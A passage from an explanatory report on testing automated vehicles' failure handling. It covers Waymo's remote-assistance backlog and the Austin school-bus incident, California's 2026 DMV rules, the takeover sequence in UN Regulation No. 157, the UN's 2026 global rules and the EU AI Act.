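On the assumed figures, a company would need 100 assistants to answer 200 requests a minute, 30 more than Waymo had on duty. The extra 30 would have to start quickly, because a ten-minute delay would leave a backlog of 600 requests. The full team could then keep up with new requests but couldn't reduce the backlog until fewer came in. Backup operators also can't help a car that has lost its connection.

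At the hearing, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company analyses demand in detail and can add assistants to meet it. Supervisors, the city's legislators, asked whether it mattered that some assistants work in the Philippines. Jain answered that their location had "no implications" for the outage. His answer is plausible if the main problem was a queue of several minutes, because Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of only 250 milliseconds to its overseas centres and 150 to its US ones.

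Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests. Jain told the hearing that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights don't need to contact an assistant. If this removed just over 30% of the requests in the example, the 70 assistants could keep up. The company also said it had given hotline staff more training, introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems and improved staffing for large incidents. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, could not say how many people the company had added and would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to its software.

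Sending cars an outage message is probably a better remedy than adding staff, because it works equally well for 100 cars or 10,000. But it removes a human check that Waymo had considered worthwhile, and it works only if the message reaches the cars. In an earthquake, the traffic lights and the mobile network may fail together. A car that never receives the message might then stop at a dark light and try to ask for help without a connection. Engineers could test this on a closed track by switching off the traffic lights, sending the outage message to half the cars and cutting the connection to the rest.

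Before December, Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor, had called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and cars that block the road. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee also recommended emergency plans for transport. These recommendations make it more likely that a well-designed drill would have included a surge, though not necessarily one large enough to expose the problem.

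### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. The details below come from its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A separate article, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, covers commercial services, but both articles use the same definitions, including the list of what a company's safety case must describe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

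| Subject | What the testing rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Calls from first responders | From 1 July 2026, staff who are aware of the car's situation pick up within 30 seconds | How many calls at once the company must be able to handle |
| Emergency geofencing | Within two minutes of an official's message, the company directs its cars to leave or avoid an area | How soon the last car must be out |
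| Latency (the delay on the connection) | The company discloses the average and maximum delay between car and assistant, and how it tested that operations can tolerate them | What delay is too long |
| Number of assistants | The company explains how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs | A minimum number, or a maximum wait |
| Incident response plans | The company describes how it tests them, for example through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises | How often to test, and what counts as a pass |

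The 30-second rule comes from AB 1777, a 2024 state law, so it was already planned before the blackout. Of these requirements, it is the most like a drill's pass condition, because anyone with a phone and a stopwatch can check it. An automated greeting wouldn't count, since the person who answers must know the car's situation. But a single test call on a quiet morning would prove little, because during the December blackout one dispatcher was on hold for more than 100 times the new limit.

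A geofencing drill should record both when the company sent its instruction and when the last car left the zone. According to the DMV's summary, cars already in the zone must leave, but a car stuck behind another one may still be there even if the company sent the instruction within two minutes.

The latency rule covers a different delay from the one that caused the backlog. In the first example, the car waits 4.3 minutes for an assistant, about a thousand times as long as the 250-millisecond delay to Waymo's overseas centres. A company could therefore report low latency even if its cars waited minutes for help. The safety case must also cover response times, but the rules require only a broad summary. Latency, particularly maximum latency, is still worth testing. According to Senator Markey's office, average one-way delays at the companies that gave figures ranged from about 100 to at least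 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. The office found no federal standard for how much delay is safe.

The testing rules require a company to monitor each driverless car and its connection continuously, using a redundant network. The company must describe its backups and what the automated driving system can do by itself if the connection fails or deteriorates. It must also explain what staff will do about cars that have stopped in a minimal risk condition, including after a network failure. It must have a strategy for bringing a car to a controlled stop if the car cannot reach that condition.

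The rules' definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't exclude stopping in a live traffic lane, so a car that stops in the middle of a ring road, as in Wuhan, could meet it. Smith has argued for four years that the industry standard behind this term should set a minimum requirement.

When a company describes how it tests its plans, the rules would accept tabletop exercises alone, in which people talk through an emergency. They may discover that nobody has the dispatcher's direct number, but they won't discover that answers take twice as long under pressure, because nobody is answering real requests.

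Companies that test driverless cars must also start sending the DMV monthly reports of "immobilizations". The definition covers a car that stops in a live lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. A car that waits ten minutes for an assistant's advice and then drives on doesn't seem to qualify, although the report form has an option for cars that a remote assistant moved by command. On a strict reading of the definition, only about 60 of December's nearly 1,600 stops would appear in these reports.

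### The freeway ban of November 2026

The new rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area of operation without suspending its whole permit. On 11 November 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. On 5 November, three of them had entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

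These incidents show why a company should test its fixes, although they had nothing to do with a shortage of assistants. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incursions into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July. The DMV said the November incidents came after corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Brian Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, writes that the department regarded them as part of a pattern that the earlier measures had not fixed.

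The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The company could test the changes it made after the blackout to the same standard by simulating a surge as large as December's, with dispatchers calling the hotline, and measuring how long the cars and callers wait for a response.

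## A remote operator's wrong answer about a school bus

Simulating a surge of requests would show how long a car waits for an answer, but not whether the answer is right. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, received a wrong answer from a remote assistant, and drove past the bus while it was picking up students. The car would have passed a drill that tested only whether it could reach a person.

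### What happened on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 am, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers who approach a bus showing these signals to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

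An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), released on 3 March. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Three of the five used the lane beside the bus after the Waymo had stopped, one overtook the waiting Waymo before the assistant replied, and one followed the Waymo.

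The NTSB has not published the images the assistant saw or how long the assistant took to answer. Its report was still preliminary in September 2026. When the investigation opened in January, the board expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so a final report may appear in early 2027. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports.

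### Reaching a person and getting a right answer

Judged by the four questions, the car stopped where it should and reached a person who could answer. That person's decision was wrong, and it isn't yet clear whether the assistant had enough information to make the right one. A drill therefore needs to measure how often requests reach an assistant separately from how often the assistant decides correctly. If 98 of 100 requests reach an assistant and 90 of those are answered correctly, the contact rate is 98%, but only 90% of requests get a correct answer.

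Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The assistant worked in Michigan, so probably held a US licence. An ordinary delay probably does not explain the wrong answer, because an image that reached Michigan the usual 150 milliseconds late should still have shown the signals the car had stopped for. A frozen image from before the bus extended its arms could explain it, but nothing published so far suggests that the image froze.

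The wording of the question may have contributed to the wrong answer. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the vehicle is another kind of bus or that its lights are off, and either would be a reason to drive on. It could also mean that the assistant can't see any signals, which isn't a reason to drive on.

The table lists what an assistant would need to answer reliably.

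| Item on the screen | Why it matters for a school bus |
|---|---|
| Separate questions about the vehicle, the lights and the stop arms | The assistant has to check each one, and the log shows which answer was wrong |
| A clip of several seconds | A flashing light is dark part of the time, and passing traffic can hide a stop arm |
| An enlarged view of the bus | The stop arm may be too small to recognise in a wide view |
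| The age of the latest image | The bus may have changed its signals since then |
| "Cannot tell" as an answer, which keeps the car stopped | Without it, an assistant who can't see the signals has to guess |

Image size matters more than one might expect. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide. A stop sign 45 centimetres wide and 30 metres away is about 25 pixels wide in the picture. If the assistant's screen shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width to fit several cameras side by side, the sign is only about six pixels wide.

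A still image can also catch a flashing light while it is dark. If a strobe light is on for a quarter of each cycle, a single image has a 75% chance of showing it off. An assistant could look carefully at a sharp, recent picture and still conclude that the lights were off.

### Who has the final say

Waymo says the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a remote assistant's answer. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the arrangement in the company's letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Markey. The system sends each request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The answer arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant takes to review the scene. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question before the assistant replies, and it can also reject the advice.

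About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A US team deals with collisions, and its specially trained members can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo says they had never used this tool outside training.

Senator Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, but more for some kinds of advice than others. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. Waymo says it checks in every software release that the car rejects unsafe paths. But when the car asks about a bus's signals, it may be asking because its own sensors left it unsure, so it has little evidence for rejecting a wrong answer.

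Some arithmetic shows how accurate the assistant would have to be. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 70%, and assistants answer 5% of such questions wrongly, whether or not the signals are active. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

P = (0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.11

The car would therefore have an 11% chance of illegally passing a school bus if it followed the advice. To bring this below 1%, assistants could make no more than about one mistake in 230 answers. Asking a second assistant would reduce the risk to about 0.6% if the two made mistakes independently. But two people looking at the same poor image may well make the same mistake.

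A car could instead stay where it is until its own sensors also detect that the signals are off. The wait is usually short, since a bus finishes loading and leaves. But a car might wait indefinitely behind a parked bus that its software had misread, and waiting cars can obstruct traffic, as they did during the San Francisco blackout. A reasonable compromise would be to require stronger evidence for moving than for staying, so that one "No" from an operator cannot outweigh strong sensor evidence that a stop arm is out.

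According to the industry position summarised in Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote operator without a steering wheel isn't driving, so the computer is responsible for safety. That division is harder to apply in the Austin case, where the car made its illegal move after a person gave it a one-word answer.

### Replaying cases with known answers

Engineers can test whether remote assistants can answer correctly from what their screen shows without putting a car near a bus. They collect recordings of real encounters, establish the correct answer for each, and show the recordings to assistants on the usual screen. The correct answer should come from a source independent of the car, such as the external cameras on the Austin bus, some of which record vehicles passing its stop arms. If engineers used the car's own classification instead, they would mark assistants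 correct for repeating the car's mistakes.

The engineers then remove one item at a time. One version of the test replaces the clip with a still image, another hides the image's age, and another leaves out the "cannot tell" option. Each assistant should see each recording only once, because people remember the answer. To test every recording in all three versions, the engineers can divide the assistants into three groups and rotate the versions, so that each group sees a different version of each recording.

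For each version, they should measure:

- how often assistants answer "No" when the signals are active, which could send the car past the bus
- how often they answer "Yes" when the signals are off, which only delays the car
- how often they answer "cannot tell"
- how long they take, including the slowest answers.

A single accuracy figure would not distinguish dangerous mistakes from inconvenient ones. If 10% of the recordings show active signals, an assistant who always answers "No" scores 90% despite missing every active signal.

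Suppose assistants give 200 answers about active signals in each version, and wrongly answer "No" 10 times with a clip and 24 times with a still image. The error rates are 5% and 12%, a difference of 7 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12. The clip very probably helps, although its benefit could be small. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because answers from the same assistant or about the same recording tend to be similar. With only 20 answers per version, the test could easily miss a difference of this size.

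The time limit should vary too. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and these goals can conflict when the picture is unclear. Engineers could give assistants 5, 10 and 30 seconds for the same kinds of recording. If errors fall sharply between 5 and 10 seconds, a target that rewards five-second answers is dangerous. Assistants who choose "cannot tell" on a truly unclear image should also receive full marks, or they will learn to guess.

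Some recordings should change partway through. The bus might extend its stop arms three seconds after the request, so an assistant who looked only at the first image would give an outdated answer. This tests situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Engineers can measure it directly by freezing the replay, blanking the screen and asking where the children were standing or which vehicles were moving.

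A separate version of the test should cover delay. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research establishing the limit for remote assistance. At Motional, another robotaxi company, information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the assistant and 80 milliseconds to travel back. If the assistant studies a still image for eight seconds, the image is 8.38 seconds old when the answer reaches the car, and the network accounts for only 0.38 seconds of that.

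### Planted cases during live work

People in a test know that somebody is checking their answers, but airport security can test screeners during normal work. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports it, then reveals that the threat was artificial.

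Planted images also make threats less rare, which may help screeners find real ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that most such misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many came from pressing the button too quickly. Remote assistants may likewise get used to giving the routine answer quickly if Waymo's cars often ask for confirmation when nothing is wrong. Letting them withdraw an answer would help only if the car hadn't already moved.

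A high detection rate with this method may reflect familiarity with the test, because screeners can come to recognise pictures from a limited library or notice that inserted objects look slightly artificial. Small samples also make the results imprecise. A screener who finds 16 of 20 planted threats has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, which is too wide to rank one screener against another.

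A robotaxi company could plant recorded bus encounters among the live requests its remote operators answer. Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training and reviews a sample of its assistants' work, so it has much of what it would need to do this. Planted cases can focus on the rare situations that matter most. Reviewing real answers is also useful, but a random sample will contain few school buses and even fewer wrong answers.

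The system must never send a real car the answer to a planted case. It must also stop planting cases when live requests start to queue, because 30 seconds spent on a test delays a waiting car by 30 seconds. Engineers must keep adding new recordings. If an assistant handles 200 requests per shift and 1% are planted, 20 shifts produce 40 results. That is too few to judge one assistant precisely, but 70 assistants would produce 2,800, which is enough to compare two versions of the screen.

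### What the correction log must hold

To a bystander, a remote assistant's wrong answer and a fault in the driving software can look the same. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and elsewhere stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on while the buses' signals were still active. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo attributed this to an August update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that the car was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle and should move out of the way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, corrected the software between 5 and 17 November, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

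The car in Austin on 12 January also stopped and then drove on, but this time an assistant had told it there were no active signals. An investigator needs the following records to tell the two kinds of error apart.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The exact question, the car's own estimate and its sensor data | Whether the software had recognised the signals before it asked |
| The images on the assistant's screen, with the times of capture and display | Whether a careful person could have answered correctly |
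| The available answers, the one chosen, the time taken and the assistant's ID | Whether the assistant misjudged the scene or lacked a suitable option |
| The answer the car received, and whether the software used or rejected it | Whether the advice affected what the car did |
| The time the car moved, and the state of the lights and stop arms at that moment | Whether a correct answer had gone out of date |
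| The versions of the driving software and the assistant's screen | Whether the problem began with an update |
| The correct answer, added later with the reviewer's name and evidence | Whether the original answer was wrong, and how anyone knows |

With these records, engineers can rerun the event in a simulator, changing the answer from "No" to "Yes". If the car still drives past the bus, the assistant's mistake wasn't the only problem. They then show the original screen to 20 assistants who don't know the case. If one answers "No", the mistake was probably the original assistant's own. If 12 do, the screen or the question is at fault, and retraining one person will change little.

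Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires remedial training. This quickly removes somebody who has misunderstood the rules, but if the screen was misleading, the next assistant is likely to make the same mistake. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless-truck developer Aurora emphasizes investigating how the error arose and may change its tools or procedures. It also starts recording when an assistant opens the software and links the session to that person's ID.

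Waymo says it logs every interaction and audits the logs regularly. It told Senator Markey that incident-level logs were confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the logs contain everything in the table. In 2025, TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide. The audit covered procedures and didn't measure how often assistants answer correctly, so the later Austin incident doesn't prove that the audit was poor.

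NHTSA now has to determine what caused a series of incidents. On 9 November 2026, it opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If assistants' answers caused some of the later incidents, better driving software alone would not have prevented them.

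Even a complete log can lead engineers to blame the wrong party if the clocks in the car and control room disagree. Suppose an assistant answers "No" at 7:55:20 and the car moves two seconds later. If the control room's clock runs five seconds fast, the log shows the answer at 7:55:25 and the movement at 7:55:22, as if the car had not waited for advice. Engineers should compare the clocks before each drill and record the difference. They should also number each message so that the car's log shows which answer the car had received before it moved.

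## The driver who does not respond: the tests in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 deals with a driver who does not respond to the car at all, unlike the person in Austin, who gave it a wrong answer. The driver may, for example, have fallen asleep while the car drives itself on a motorway. The regulation sets out when the car must ask the driver to take over, how it must warn the driver, how long it must wait and how it must stop. Authorities check these points before they approve a car model, so approval includes something close to a failure drill.

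The regulation applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods while a driver sits ready to take over. Drivers can use them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited the systems to 60 km/h. The current version, the 01 series of amendments, allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the EU, Japan and the UK but not the US or China.

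The requirements below come from UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the 01 series text, which took effect in January 2023. UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a list of amendments since updated, summarises four later supplements. The summaries mention no change to the waiting time or the braking limit, but the fourth supplement revised the wording about the system's status after an engine start.

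### How the car judges that the driver is available

The car must check that the driver is in the seat, has fastened the belt and is able to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand".

Detecting sleep is harder. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds have shown that the driver is available. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. Once the driver counts as unavailable, the car must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

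Requiring two signs guards against a mistake in one, but the regulation doesn't require them to come from different sensors. If both come from one camera, sunglasses could make both wrong. A drill should therefore include a driver with sunglasses and another whose head nods with the car's movement.

### From the takeover request to the stop

Once the car has asked the driver to take over, the sequence is as follows:

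1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It also shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel and switches off any film or game on its built-in displays.
2. Within 4 seconds, the car makes the warning more intense. Unless it is standing still, it must now include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a tug of the brakes.
3. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it normally may not stop yet.
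4. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins an automatic stop, known as a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
5. When the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off, the car may not move without manual input, and the driver can't use the system again until the next engine start.

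After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the car may begin the automatic stop at once and brake harder.

The regulation defines what counts as a response more carefully than Boeing's three-second standard did. The driver can switch the system off by using the off switch, overriding the system while holding the steering wheel, or taking hold of the wheel. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that their eyes are mainly on the road ahead, so a sleeping driver whose hand falls onto the wheel would not pass. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel doesn't switch the system off.

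However, the sequence doesn't require the car to contact anyone else, such as the manufacturer, a control room or an ambulance. The warnings or the stop may be enough if the driver is asleep, but a driver who has had a heart attack needs medical help. If the driver could not respond, the car would fail a drill that tests whether the system reaches a person with authority to act.

### How far the car travels

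Two parts make up the distance from the takeover request to the stop:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the wait and a is the deceleration. The table assumes a wait of exactly 10 seconds at constant speed, followed by steady braking at 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance during the wait | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
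| 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 seconds |
| 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 seconds |

The real distance could be shorter, because the car may slow down during the wait. It could also be much longer, because 10 seconds is a minimum and 4 metres per second squared is an upper limit. A car that braked half as hard from 130 km/h would need 326 metres to stop instead of 163. The rule on waiting sets no latest time for the automatic stop to begin, except that the car must be able to stop before an event it knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit. A car that waited a minute at 130 km/h would travel nearly 2.2 kilometres before it started to brake. An authority could still object that this was unreasonably risky, but it would have no numerical limit to cite. A drill for a similar machine should set a maximum wait as well as a minimum.

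A sleeping driver adds to the distance because the car first has to notice the problem. Suppose the driver shows the last two signs of being awake and falls asleep immediately afterwards. The car may take 30 seconds to judge the driver unavailable, warn for another 15 and then wait 10 after the takeover request. At 130 km/h, it covers almost 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds, and stops after about 2.15 kilometres. (A good system would notice closed eyes sooner, and the regulation allows it to act at any time.)

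The 10-second wait is also too long for dangers that the car has only just detected. At 130 km/h, its sensors must have a range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in just over 4 seconds. If the system waited 10 seconds for the driver to deal with a blocked lane, the car would hit the obstacle. The regulation therefore requires the system to stop for a blocked lane by itself. Braking at 4 metres per second squared would take 163 metres, which is too far, but braking at 5 would take about 130.

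### Testing a driver who does nothing

The manufacturer must demonstrate the whole sequence, and the approval authority must verify it. The authority chooses the test settings and records them so that others can repeat the test. The pass criteria come directly from the regulation's technical requirements.

| What the driver does in the test | What the car must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Leaves the seat for more than a second, or unbuckles the belt | Issue a takeover request |
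| Sits still and shows no sign of being available | Warn as soon as fewer than two signs remain from the last 30 seconds, and issue a takeover request within 15 seconds of that warning |
| Ignores the takeover request | Make the warning more intense within 4 seconds, then begin an automatic stop no sooner than 10 seconds after the request |
| Continues to do nothing during the automatic stop | Keep braking until it stands still, with hazard lights on |
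| Tries to switch the system on again after the stop | Refuse until the next engine start |

An observer could check most of these conditions with a stopwatch, but the regulation is inconsistent about the hazard lights. Under the technical requirements, the car must switch them on when the automatic stop begins, but the list of checks includes only that they come on when the car reaches a standstill. If they came on only then, drivers behind a car stopping from 130 km/h would have just its brake lights to warn them for 9 seconds. An observer should apply the stricter version.

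The regulation doesn't specify how many times to repeat these checks. A system that fails to stop half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing a single run. The authority may add tests, so it could repeat the sequence at several speeds, in the dark and with different drivers.

These checks mostly take place on a test track. Authorities also test each model on public roads, but there the car must be free of faults, and the road scenarios don't include a driver who fails to respond. This is sensible, because a deliberate stop on a busy motorway would endanger other people, but it means the tests don't cover how drivers behind the car react.

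### Testing a failed sensor

The regulation also requires a form of fault injection. The authority must check how the system reacts to a fault in a single unit, such as a sensor or control computer, by feeding in the signals that the faulty unit would produce. A similar method would have improved Boeing's simulator tests. The authority must also make sure the tests cover what the driver sees and whether the driver can still control the car.

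To pass, the car must issue a takeover request immediately after detecting any failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements. If the driver doesn't respond, the usual sequence follows, so an authority could test a faulty sensor and an unresponsive driver in one run. Covering the camera that watches the driver would be a useful variant, since the car should then warn that it can no longer monitor enough signs that the driver is available.

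This condition is weak because it applies only after the system detects a fault. A lidar whose error grows slowly may never trigger an alarm, as with the forklift parked in front of a wall. The regulation does require continuous self-checks. After each start, for instance, the system must have detected at least one object at its full declared range. This check would catch a dirty lidar with reduced range, but not one that measured every distance 3 metres too long.

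The regulation requires the authority to test a fault in at least one unit and forbids it to test simultaneous faults in several. An authority could therefore approve a system with 10 units after testing one of the 10 single faults and none of the 45 pairs. There is a reasonable case for the limit, because the number of combinations grows quickly and two independent faults are very unlikely to occur at the same moment. The manufacturer must also analyse a much wider range of hazards on paper, and the authority inspects that analysis. But faults with a shared cause, such as a bent bracket that holds two sensors, aren't independent. Manufacturers should test these pairs themselves, because the authority's fault test doesn't cover them.

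### What the car must record

Each car must have a data recorder that stores at least the following events:

- the driver switching the system on or off, and how the driver switched it off
- each takeover request and its reason, such as a planned event, an unavailable driver, an unbuckled belt or a system failure
- the beginning of an automatic stop
- the beginning and end of an emergency manoeuvre
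- severe failures of the system or the vehicle
- detected collisions
- any moment when the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input.

Each entry includes the date, the time and the software version. The data must survive a crash, remain readable without the car's main power supply and be protected against tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a note in the regulation, a capacity of 2,500 entries is equivalent to six months of use, or about 14 a day.

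This is enough to establish whether the system or the driver was in control, which is the recorder's main purpose, but it is not a full correction log. The list of reasons for switching off has no separate entry for a driver who takes the wheel in answer to a request, or for the system switching itself off after an automatic stop. The car also does not have to record when it came to a standstill, when it intensified the warning or what the driver was looking at. An investigator could see that the car issued a request and began to stop, but might not be able to tell whether the driver slept through the warnings or never received them.

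Each logged time may also be wrong by up to a second. If the log shows an automatic stop 10 seconds after the request, the real interval could be from 8 to 12 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres every second. Testers therefore need their own clock to verify the 10-second minimum.

### A stop in the lane, and a driver who is only pretending

Critics of automated lane keeping can object that a car may pass every test and still stop in a live lane, which the Wuhan outage showed to be dangerous. This followed from the original 60 km/h rules, which were written for slow motorway traffic. UNECE responded in the 01 series by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during an automatic stop. The car must aim to stop where the risk is lowest, such as on a hard shoulder.

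That is an improvement, but the car may still stop in a traffic lane. The regulation lists the slowest lane and the car's own lane among the possible stopping places, and the car should change lanes only if this reduces the risk. Slower systems don't have to be able to change lanes.

Another objection is that a test driver who has agreed to do nothing isn't asleep. This hardly matters for testing the brakes, the warnings and the hazard lights, because the car reacts to the lack of a response whatever the cause. But the test driver may not reproduce the eye and head movements of a person who is falling asleep, so the test may not show whether the car would detect real drowsiness. It also can't show how well a person drives just after being woken by an alarm.

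UNECE deals with the detection problem by requiring manufacturers to document their evidence for the signs they use. It lists tests with real users as one suitable way to validate them, but manufacturers can choose others. If the driver doesn't wake, the main safeguard is that the car stops by itself.

The harder case is a driver who wakes halfway through the warnings and takes the wheel. The car hands over control after one sign of attention, such as looking at the road, and a person may give that sign before understanding the traffic. Researchers could study this in a driving simulator by issuing takeover requests to tired volunteers at unpredictable times, measuring how well each person steers for the next 30 seconds, and comparing the results with those of rested volunteers. Otherwise, a fast response could count as a success even if the driver then drifted into the next lane.

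### The UN's global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the same UN forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, including vehicles without a driver. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. There are two because countries approve vehicles in different ways. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, countries can build the Global Technical Regulation into their own laws and use it with either government approval or self-certification by manufacturers. The UN Regulation lets countries recognise one another's approvals.

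The new rules depend less on fixed tests. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the working group's co-chair said the drafts rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass criteria. This is understandable for robotaxis, since no list of track tests could cover a whole city, but it gives the company more freedom to decide what counts as an adequate response to a failure.

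The new rules keep some of the sequence for unresponsive drivers. AUTOCRYPT reports that a system that relies on a person as backup must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for a safe, controlled state. The records will be more informative than those under Regulation No. 157, because amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs require images to be stored from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it.

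The largest gap in the rules concerns remote operators. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, a summary of the working group's plans, lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions do not address. The rules therefore do not specify how quickly an assistant must answer or what the assistant must see, and companies have to look to local rules such as California's. A fleet could be approved without being tested for the kind of backlog that Waymo's cars caused in San Francisco.

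The reporting of unsafe stops may be another gap. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering association SAE pointed out that the draft required no report when a vehicle stopped successfully but in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place. The statistics might therefore leave out a car that stopped just beyond a bend, even though they would include one that failed to stop.

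Regulation No. 157 remains in force alongside the new rules, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a supplement under which it would not apply to a lane keeping system already approved under the new regulation. Manufacturers could then choose the route with fewer prescribed tests. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, published by the FIA, the international motoring federation, the FIA's Stefano Ammirati said the global rules should be seen as the start of an evolving framework and not as definitive validation of the technology.

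### What the EU AI Act requires instead

The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of system but prescribes no comparable test. Most of its technical requirements apply to "high-risk" AI. This category includes AI for certain uses, such as recruiting staff, scoring credit and keeping road traffic management or water supply safe. It also includes AI safety components in some regulated products, such as lifts.

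| Subject | What the AI Act requires | What Regulation No. 157 specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | The system automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | A list of events, each with a date, a time accurate to within a second and, where relevant, a reason |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can understand the system's limits, override it and bring it to a safe stop | When the car must ask for help, how it must warn and how long it must wait |
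| Robustness (Article 15) | The system is as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans | A simulated fault in at least one unit, followed by a takeover request |

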